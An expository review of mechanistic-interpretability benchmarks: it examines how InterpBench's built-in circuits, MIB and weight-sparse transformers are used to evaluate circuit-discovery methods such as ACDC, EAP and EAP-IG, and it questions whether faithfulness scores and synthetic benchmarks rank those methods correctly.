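SIIT trains networks with interchange interventions, so Gupta and colleagues checked the results with two other kinds of ablation. Replacing a node outside the circuit with its average had almost no effect, as with interchange interventions, but replacing it with zero changed answers in half of the 16 networks. The team also ablated all the outside nodes at once. The table shows results for five of the networks, with mean ablation before the slash and zero ablation after it.

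| Task | Largest effect of one outside node | Accuracy with all outside nodes ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far | 0.09 / 0.43 | 0% / 13% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets | 0.00 / 1.00 | 53% / 25% |
| Extract the unique tokens | 0.04 / 0.11 | 89% / 54% |
| Abbreviate each token | 0.00 / 0.00 | 74% / 89% |
| Label tokens as positive, negative or neutral by emoji | 0.00 / 0.00 | 100% / 100% |

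Gupta and colleagues suggest that the zero-ablation results may mean either that the circuits are not entirely true or that zero ablation is unreliable, as many researchers already believe. Their spam detector supports the second explanation, because zeroing the nodes in its circuit never changed its answers, although swapping them always did.

Constant contributions could explain much of the pattern. If an outside node always adds 1, its average is also 1, so only zero ablation removes anything. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside nodes with large effects under zero ablation varied little. If so, the answer key correctly lists the parts that carry information about the input, but those parts can't do the task alone.

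The results for ablating all outside nodes at once are harder to explain this way. If these nodes were constant, replacing any number of them with their averages would change nothing. But accuracy fell in most of the networks, so some outside nodes must vary with the input, or at least with the position, and their combined variation affects the output. The team points out that ablating many nodes can push a network into states it never normally reaches, and that numerical tasks are sensitive because an error of 0.05 counts as wrong. But for the fraction of "x", accuracy was still only 84% when they allowed errors of up to 0.25, which is a large margin for an answer between 0 and 1.

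### Backups and lookup tables

Anders and Garriga-Alonso worry that when SIIT swaps only one unused node at a time, the unused nodes can "take turns" as backups, so they may affect the output together even if none does alone.

Suppose a program computes 3x + 2 by adding the input x to a variable A = 2x + 2. A network could keep three copies of x in unused nodes B, C and D and output A plus the median of the copies. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source:

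- Without a swap, the answer is 4 + 1 = 5.
- Swapping A gives 12 + 1 = 13, as the program predicts.
- Swapping B makes the copies 5, 1 and 1. The median is still 1 and the answer is still 5.
- Swapping B and C makes the median 5, and the answer becomes 9.

This network passes every swap of a single node, even though its supposedly unused nodes do part of the computation. The random group swaps used for the 69 later InterpBench networks would detect this half the time, but the 16 networks in the ablation tests were made before that change. Backup nodes may therefore account for some of the accuracy those 16 networks lost, though nobody has shown this.

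Some of the tasks also have little algorithm to find. Anders and Garriga-Alonso judged that some of the early InterpBench tasks don't work as intended and that others are pure memorisation. For example, a network needs only a table with an entry for each word in its vocabulary to decide whether a word has an odd number of letters. They considered five tasks the most robust, but zeroing a node outside the known circuit changed answers in all five of the corresponding networks. Of the eight networks where it changed nothing, seven apply a fixed rule to each token separately, so the cleanest known circuits mostly belong to the simplest tasks. Tan and colleagues also set aside 48 InterpBench networks because their circuits matched those of eight others.

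### More than one correct explanation

Even if the known circuit is correct, it may not be the only correct one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues found that explanations of a small XOR network are far from identifiable. They counted 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also used swaps to test two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to match these algorithms to parts of the network.

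The problem grew with network size, from a median of 38 circuit interpretations with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which offers some hope for models that do many things. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't identify a unique circuit either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

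The ambiguity arises partly because the test is weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network with two redundant paths. The input X is 0 or 1, nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Zeroing either node alone leaves every answer correct. The circuits "A", "B" and "A and B" are therefore all perfectly faithful, and choosing the smallest still leaves a tie between "A" and "B".

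Swapping in values from another input rules out two of the explanations. When X is 0 and A is given the value it has when X is 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The same swap on B rules out the circuit containing only A, so "A and B" is the only explanation left. Further interventions can only reduce the number of remaining explanations. The interventions to add are obvious in this example, but nobody knows how to choose them in a large network.

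Building the circuit into the network removes this kind of redundancy. If the chosen circuit contains only A, SIIT's strictness loss should stop B from acting as a second path. The builder also knows that at least one explanation fits the network.

But that explanation may not be the only one, because the incompatible algorithms in the XOR network also had perfect swap scores. In the network that computes the fraction of "x", the MLP layer could mark the letters that aren't "x" instead of those that are, and the network could subtract the average of the marks from 1. With "xacx" as the base and "xxxa" as the source, swapping the marks gives 0.75 under either method, so the swap score doesn't distinguish them even though the marks mean opposite things. Many different sets of neurons inside the layer might also account for its output.

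A discovery method that finds a different circuit from the known one could therefore still be right. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) allows for this by calling InterpBench's circuits "reference circuits" and judging candidates by their behaviour, so a different circuit that behaves the same way can still score well.

### When a sparse autoencoder disagrees with the answer key

The ambiguity is worse for features, because SIIT doesn't fix any directions. If an SAE didn't find the expected features in one of the multi-circuit networks that Anders and Garriga-Alonso built, the SAE might have missed them, or the network might not represent the task as intended. The second explanation is plausible because a compressed Tracr network changed the encoding of a variable and still sorted correctly.

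A researcher can test whether the SAE missed a variable or the answer key is wrong by looking for the variable without the SAE. This involves using the program's labels to search for a direction that carries the variable, swapping only that direction between inputs, and checking the results against the program on new pairs. The SAE missed something real if the predictions hold, and the answer key is wrong that such a direction exists if none works.

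However, such searches can succeed too easily. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 proof that, in general, existing methods for matching algorithms to networks can find matches even in random networks. The researcher therefore has to limit the search to simple maps, such as single directions, and should repeat it on a network with random weights. Gupta and colleagues suggest the more direct remedy of training future networks with SIIT on chosen subspaces inside a component, so that the builder knows where each variable should be.

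For now, an SAE's success on such a network is more informative than its failure. An SAE is trained without labels, so it is unlikely to find the program's variables by chance. If it fails to find them, the cause could be the SAE or the network.

### Circuits that people found

Evaluations can instead use natural models and treat the circuits researchers have already found in them as ground truth. The usual choice is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The model is clearly realistic, but the known circuit is itself a research finding and is incomplete.

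Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out that the circuit doesn't account for all of the model's performance on the task and that several of its heads are redundant. For example, two of them attend to the previous token. Ablating a component can also make it look unimportant, because some language models have components that start to contribute only when others are ablated.

The first MLP layer, which the circuit's discoverers didn't study, is a clear gap in the known circuit. Swapping its activations nearly always changes the model's answer, but according to Gupta and colleagues, the reference circuit used to evaluate ACDC doesn't include it. A discovery method that returned this layer would therefore score lower, even though the layer does affect the answer.

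Faithfulness can't settle such disputes, because the score depends on how it is measured. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work showing that seemingly minor choices in the ablation procedure change faithfulness scores considerably. *MIB* calls faithfulness a "fuzzy" measure and therefore trained its own network with a built-in circuit to count correct and incorrect connections directly.

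There are also reasons to expect a language model to have several good circuits for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful. Part of the argument is that even 40 components have about a trillion possible subsets, so many subsets will add up to nearly the same output vector. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, small differences between these vectors don't change the answer.

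Experiments on real models also suggest that more than one circuit can produce the same behavior. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways produced the answer in parallel. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so tests on confident answers may have a better-defined target. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

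### Making learned circuits easier to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make natural circuits simpler without choosing them in advance. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

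For each of 20 simple tasks, the team then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with every other node held at its average value. These nodes are much smaller than those in InterpBench. A node can be, for example, a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits in ordinary models that predict text just as well.

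One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies that mark's type to the end of the string.

Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model failed in this way, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction of a new failure is better evidence for the explanation than its ability to reproduce the answers it was fitted to.

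The sparse models are clearer but less capable. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team doesn't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Some nodes still take part in several unrelated tasks. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, these models do come with a straightforward guarantee of few connections and no interference weights.

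Training a model to have sparse weights doesn't make its circuits certain. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but found that the search for circuits can return ones the model doesn't use. In one test, the researcher invented a nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also responded to different things in the pruned circuit than in the full model.

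Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the first. During the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The full model wasn't relying on this shortcut, because it gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender. But many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on these same-gender sentences.

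These tests mostly set removed nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The replication's author thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun, and attributes the problem to the search, not to weight-sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit's nodes badly damages performance, but they accept that ablating with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A commenter on the replication explains that a search free to remove many nodes can pick ones whose effects cancel out. The commenter proposes ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, much as the later version of SIIT swaps random groups of unused nodes.

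## What the tests say about circuit-discovery methods and whether the results carry over

On small networks with known circuits, ACDC and a refined form of edge attribution patching (EAP) find the circuit more accurately than plain EAP and the original form of subnetwork probing. On language models, the refinement to EAP still tends to help, but much of the rest of the ranking changes. These changes weaken the usual argument for synthetic benchmarks, which is that a method will fail on a real model if it fails on an easy known circuit.

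### Scoring a method against a known circuit

Most discovery methods score every edge (a connection between two components), and the researcher keeps the edges that score above some threshold. If the circuit is known, the researcher can compute the share of its edges that the method kept and the share of all other edges that it kept by mistake. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second as the threshold falls. The larger the area under this curve (AUROC), the better the method.

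Suppose a network has five edges, two of them in the circuit. A method scores the circuit edges 0.9 and 0.4, and the others 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 keeps one circuit edge and one other edge. Lowering it to 0.3 keeps both circuit edges and still only one other. The area under the ROC curve is the share of all pairings of a circuit edge with another edge in which the circuit edge scores higher. In this example, that is five of six pairs, or 0.83. A perfect method has an area of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

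### Four ways to search for a circuit

**ACDC** ablates one edge at a time, so it needs a run of the network for every edge and is slow on large models.

**Subnetwork probing** learns a mask, which is a set of numbers that control how much of each component's activation gets through. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to preserve the network's behaviour, with a penalty that favours closing off as many components as possible. An edgewise version learns a number for each edge instead.

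**EAP** estimates what ACDC measures. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

score = (u's activation on this input − u's activation on the altered input) × gradient at v

where the gradient is how fast the measure of performance changes with v's input. One forward and one backward run give the scores of all edges, but the estimate assumes that the measure changes in a straight line.

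**EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** averages the gradient over several points between the altered and the original activations. Suppose the measure rises one-for-one with an activation up to 1, then stays flat. The activation is 2 on the original input and 0 on the altered one, so swapping in the altered value lowers the measure by 1. EAP gives the edge a score of 0 because the gradient at 2 is zero. At five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradient is 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which averages 0.4. Multiplying by the difference of 2 gives 0.8, much closer to the true drop of 1.

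### InterpBench's rankings

Gupta and colleagues ran these methods on InterpBench's 16 main networks and compared their AUROCs. The effect size below is the chance that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen network is higher than the other method's on a separately drawn random network, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing (nodes) | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
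| Subnetwork probing (edges) | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the original form of subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but with only 16 networks the test could easily miss a modest difference. On one network, which decides whether a word has an odd number of letters, ACDC did worse than every method except EAP, and the team couldn't say why.

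The third row looks odd because an effect size so close to 0.5 shouldn't be significant with 16 networks. The paper names a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, which would give a p-value of about 0.7 here. The printed p-values fit a paired test, which compares two methods network by network. The smallest p-value in the paper, 0.000031, is 1 in 32,768, the lowest that a paired test on 16 networks can produce. ACDC's lead over edgewise subnetwork probing is therefore small but fairly consistent, though it would not remain significant after a strict correction for the paper's ten comparisons.

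Arthur Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC in 2023, found no clear difference between it and subnetwork probing. They used only a few tasks and relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. Gupta and colleagues present their clearer result as a benefit of knowing the circuits in advance.

Part of the new gap comes from how the node version of subnetwork probing was scored. It returns only components, so an edge was counted as found whenever the method kept both of its ends. If a circuit runs from A to B to C, this rule also adds the edge from A to C, whether or not the circuit uses it. The edgewise version avoids this problem, and ACDC's effect size against it is 0.541, compared with 0.742 against the node version. So most of ACDC's advantage over subnetwork probing seems to come from choosing edges rather than nodes.

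### Small gradients

Gupta and colleagues have another explanation for the weak results of subnetwork probing and EAP. Both methods depend on gradients, which are very small in the SIIT networks, whereas ACDC swaps activations directly and doesn't use gradients.

EAP's low scores must come from gradients that are misleadingly small for some edges and not for others, as in the example where the measure goes flat. If every gradient were a hundred times smaller, every EAP score would shrink by the same factor, and the order of the edges and the AUROC would stay the same. SIIT may well encourage flat regions, since it trains a network on full swaps of activations and never on small changes. EAP-IG, which samples the gradient at points between the two activations, did well on the same networks.

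The measure of performance may also affect EAP's results. On the 14 classification tasks, the team ran EAP with cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the correct answer's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that answer. The gradient is −0.01 when p is 0.99 and −0.0001 when p is 0.9999, so the inputs on which the network is most confident hardly count. Any very confident network would have this problem, whether or not SIIT produced it. Running EAP again with a measure that doesn't level off would help separate the two causes.

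### One known circuit beside four language models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, allows a more direct comparison because it tests the same methods on a network with a known circuit and on language models. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The benchmark's team used the SIIT losses to train the network with the known circuit to perform indirect object identification.

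The team included it because completeness is hard to measure otherwise. A circuit is complete if it contains everything that matters for the task. Ablating a circuit and checking that performance collapses doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because removing only part of a complete circuit is often enough to make performance collapse.

On the language models, the team can only measure faithfulness:

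faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Each term in the faithfulness formula is a logit difference, the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the answer to an altered input. If the gap is 4 in the full model, −1 with everything ablated and 3 in the circuit, faithfulness is (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 0.8. The team computes faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the resulting curve and a flat line at 1, which represents perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. Circuits with less than a tenth of the edges make up a tenth of the range, so CMD gives little weight to the small circuits that people usually want to read.

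The table shows the two language models on which the team could run every method, both doing indirect object identification.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned replacement | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
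| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacement from an altered input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node version of EAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Node version of EAP | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

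Exact edge patching swaps each edge in turn and measures the real effect that EAP only estimates. It was the best method on GPT-2, but on the known circuit its AUROC was 0.28, worse than random scores. The team suggests that it may have suffered from testing each edge alone and from having fewer examples, because it is slow. But having too few examples would normally pull an AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it. The method tended to rate the circuit's edges as less important than the others, and it is unclear why.

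Across the ten real methods, the known-circuit column has a rank correlation of about zero with GPT-2 and 0.65 with Qwen. GPT-2 and Qwen correlate at only 0.47 with each other, so disagreement with one language model isn't a weakness specific to synthetic networks. Exact edge patching causes much of the disagreement. Without it, the two language models correlate at 0.89, clearly higher than the known circuit's correlations with them, which are 0.35 and 0.58. These figures are rough because they rest on nine or ten methods and a single synthetic network.

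Some of the mismatch comes from the scores. On the language models, EAP did much better with replacement values from an altered input than with average values. The team expected this because CMD also ablates with values from altered inputs. On the known circuit, average values did slightly better. AUROC measures only whether the right edges rank first, so a method gains no advantage from using the same ablation as the evaluation. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

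Plain EAP also did far better on this network than on Gupta and colleagues' 16. It scored 0.73 to 0.78, which matched or beat one of the two versions of EAP-IG. The MIB team used the logit difference, which doesn't level off as a network becomes confident, so the better score is consistent with the idea that cross-entropy was partly responsible for EAP's poor results on the 16 networks. It is only weak evidence, because the task and the training run also differed.

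Whether EAP's weakness reappears in language models depends on the score. By MIB's CMD score, EAP comes within 0.05 of the input-averaging EAP-IG on ten of the benchmark's eleven combinations of model and task. By its other score, the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards finding the components that help performance, EAP is worse on all eleven. MIB doesn't test ACDC, InterpBench's other leading method, so it can't show whether ACDC still ranks highly on language models.

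MIB's second track tests methods for finding where a model stores a given variable. In one task, the variable is the "carry the one" in two-digit addition, and every method performed at about chance on Gemma 2 2B. This result is hard to interpret without a known answer. The methods may have missed the variable, Gemma may store it in some nonlinear form, or Gemma may not use a carry variable at all. The last explanation would be much less likely in a network trained to carry.

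Newer methods often have no score on a known circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-discovery methods. Some averaged the scores of several existing methods, and another discarded edges whose effect changed sign from one sample of the data to the next. Several matched or beat the best earlier faithfulness results on language models, but the known-circuit column is blank for all the new entries, so it is unknown whether they also find more of the right edges.

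### When the worse circuit gets the better score

That gap matters more because faithfulness does not reliably identify the better circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026) argue in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that many circuits can preserve the same behaviour. In October 2026, Chuqin Geng and colleagues reported in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that when two circuits are equally large, the less accurate one can get the higher faithfulness score.

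They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in pretrained language models with published circuits. Three of those tasks use GPT-2 small and the fourth uses a four-layer model that has only attention layers. For each circuit they measured two things:

- Faithfulness, on 100 prompts, is how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's.
- Agreement, on 100 other prompts, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. (For one task they counted correct answers instead.)

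A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with lower agreement has higher faithfulness. The agreement measure always replaces activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. Faithfulness was also measured with averages and zeros as replacements.

The first test examined the scores without any discovery method. Edited circuits were made by removing some components from the known or published circuit and adding the same number of others. With replacement values taken from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of pairs of these edited circuits in the language-model tasks and 0.7 to 16.3% in InterpBench. With zeros as the replacement values, the errors were far larger. In a task where GPT-2 must complete a year with a later one, faithfulness misranked 53% of pairs, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was on average 25.5 percentage points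 less accurate.

They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method returned. All results in the table use replacements from other prompts, and the agreement figures are averages over the tasks.

| Method | Agreement, InterpBench | Agreement, language models | Misranked pairs, InterpBench | Misranked pairs, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 87% | 75% | 7.2% | 15.9% |
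| EAP-IG | 100% | 79% | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| ACDC | 98% | 79% | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| Subnetwork probing (edges) | 98% | 64% | 16.2% | 13.2% |

Most of these mistakes did little harm. In the language-model tasks, the favoured circuit scored 0.9 to 2 points lower on agreement, on average. With 100 prompts and three replacements for each, one point is three answers in 300. The two measures will also naturally disagree sometimes, because a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer, while a larger change may not flip a confident one. The results with zeros are harder to dismiss, because faithfulness misranked 41% of the pairs from language models and 29% of those from InterpBench.

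InterpBench correctly showed that misranking occurs but was a poor guide to how common it is. The rate was about twice as high in the language models. EAP-IG had the lowest rate on InterpBench and the highest on the language models, while the reverse was true of edgewise subnetwork probing. One reason for EAP-IG's low rate on InterpBench is that nearly all of its circuits there agreed with the full network every time, and the resulting ties don't count as misranked.

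The agreement columns are also relevant to the rankings of the methods. EAP comes last on InterpBench because of two networks, where it averaged 26% and 59%, compared with 98% on the other eight. On the language models, it trails EAP-IG by only four points and beats edgewise subnetwork probing, which did badly on the acronym-completion task.

Geng and colleagues think misranking happens because ablation changes the inputs that the circuit's components receive. A circuit can then score well by working well on the replaced signals, even if it is a worse account of what the model normally does. To test this, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts and whose agreement differed by at least half a point. They restored some of the full model's original signals outside the two circuits and recomputed faithfulness. In 96 pairs, some choice of signals reversed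 the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring signals at about 5% of the places where they enter a component was enough, which typically meant a single component.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the wrong rankings, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute, since the search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. It would help to know how often the same search overturns correct rankings. Geng and colleagues also point out that agreement is itself measured under ablation, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them.

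### The minimum-bar argument

The people who build synthetic benchmarks mostly accept that a method's success on them doesn't prove much, but they argue that failure is evidence against the method. Lindner and colleagues describe compiled networks as a minimum bar for interpretability methods, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat results on SynthSAEBench as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis and argue that if a method can't find accurate circuits there, it won't give faithful results in the largest language models.

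The argument works if the synthetic network is easier in every respect that the method depends on. InterpBench's networks are easier in that they are small, do one task and have little or no superposition. But they may be harder for methods that use gradients. If SIIT makes a network less sensitive to small changes than ordinary training does, EAP can fail on InterpBench for a reason that does not apply to a language model.

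Exact edge patching is the plainest counterexample. A researcher who used MIB's known circuit as a minimum bar would have rejected the method before trying it on GPT-2, where it ranked first on both of the benchmark's scores. Rejecting it would have been a smaller loss on Qwen, where it did poorly by CMD. The counterexample isn't conclusive, because the GPT-2 scores measure faithfulness, and a high faithfulness score doesn't prove that the method found the right edges.

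Knowing why a method failed helps show whether it will fail in other networks. The node version of subnetwork probing can't identify which edges between its chosen components matter, and that will be true in any network. It is less clear whether EAP's failure carries over. Natural networks also have flat regions, and Seth and colleagues describe a newer variant, EAP-GP, that takes a curved path between the two activations because a straight path can cross flat regions. EAP's lower scores on one of MIB's two measures also suggest that its estimates lose accuracy in language models. So EAP's deficit on InterpBench probably carries over to natural networks, though its size may differ.

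Passing a test is less informative, even for a method with an excellent AUROC, because a language model has so many more edges that the method could wrongly include. In a small network with 10 circuit edges and 100 others, a method that keeps 90% of the circuit's edges and 5% of the rest would return 9 correct edges and 5 wrong ones. In a model with 100 circuit edges and 30,000 others, it would return 90 correct edges and 1,500 wrong ones. Only 6% of the edges it returned would then belong to the circuit, even though both results are the same point on the ROC curve. Even a modest step towards realism also made circuits harder to find, as Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC usually scored lower on SIIT networks than on the compiled networks they came from.

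One could test whether SIIT training causes EAP's failure without identifying any more circuits. Gupta and colleagues trained natural networks on some of the same tasks. In each of these networks, one could swap each edge in turn, measure the real effect and compare it with EAP's estimate, then do the same in the matching SIIT network. If the estimates are equally bad in both, EAP's failure on InterpBench is a good reason to expect it to fail on natural networks of that size. If they are bad only in the SIIT network, the low score mainly reflects how the benchmark's networks were trained.
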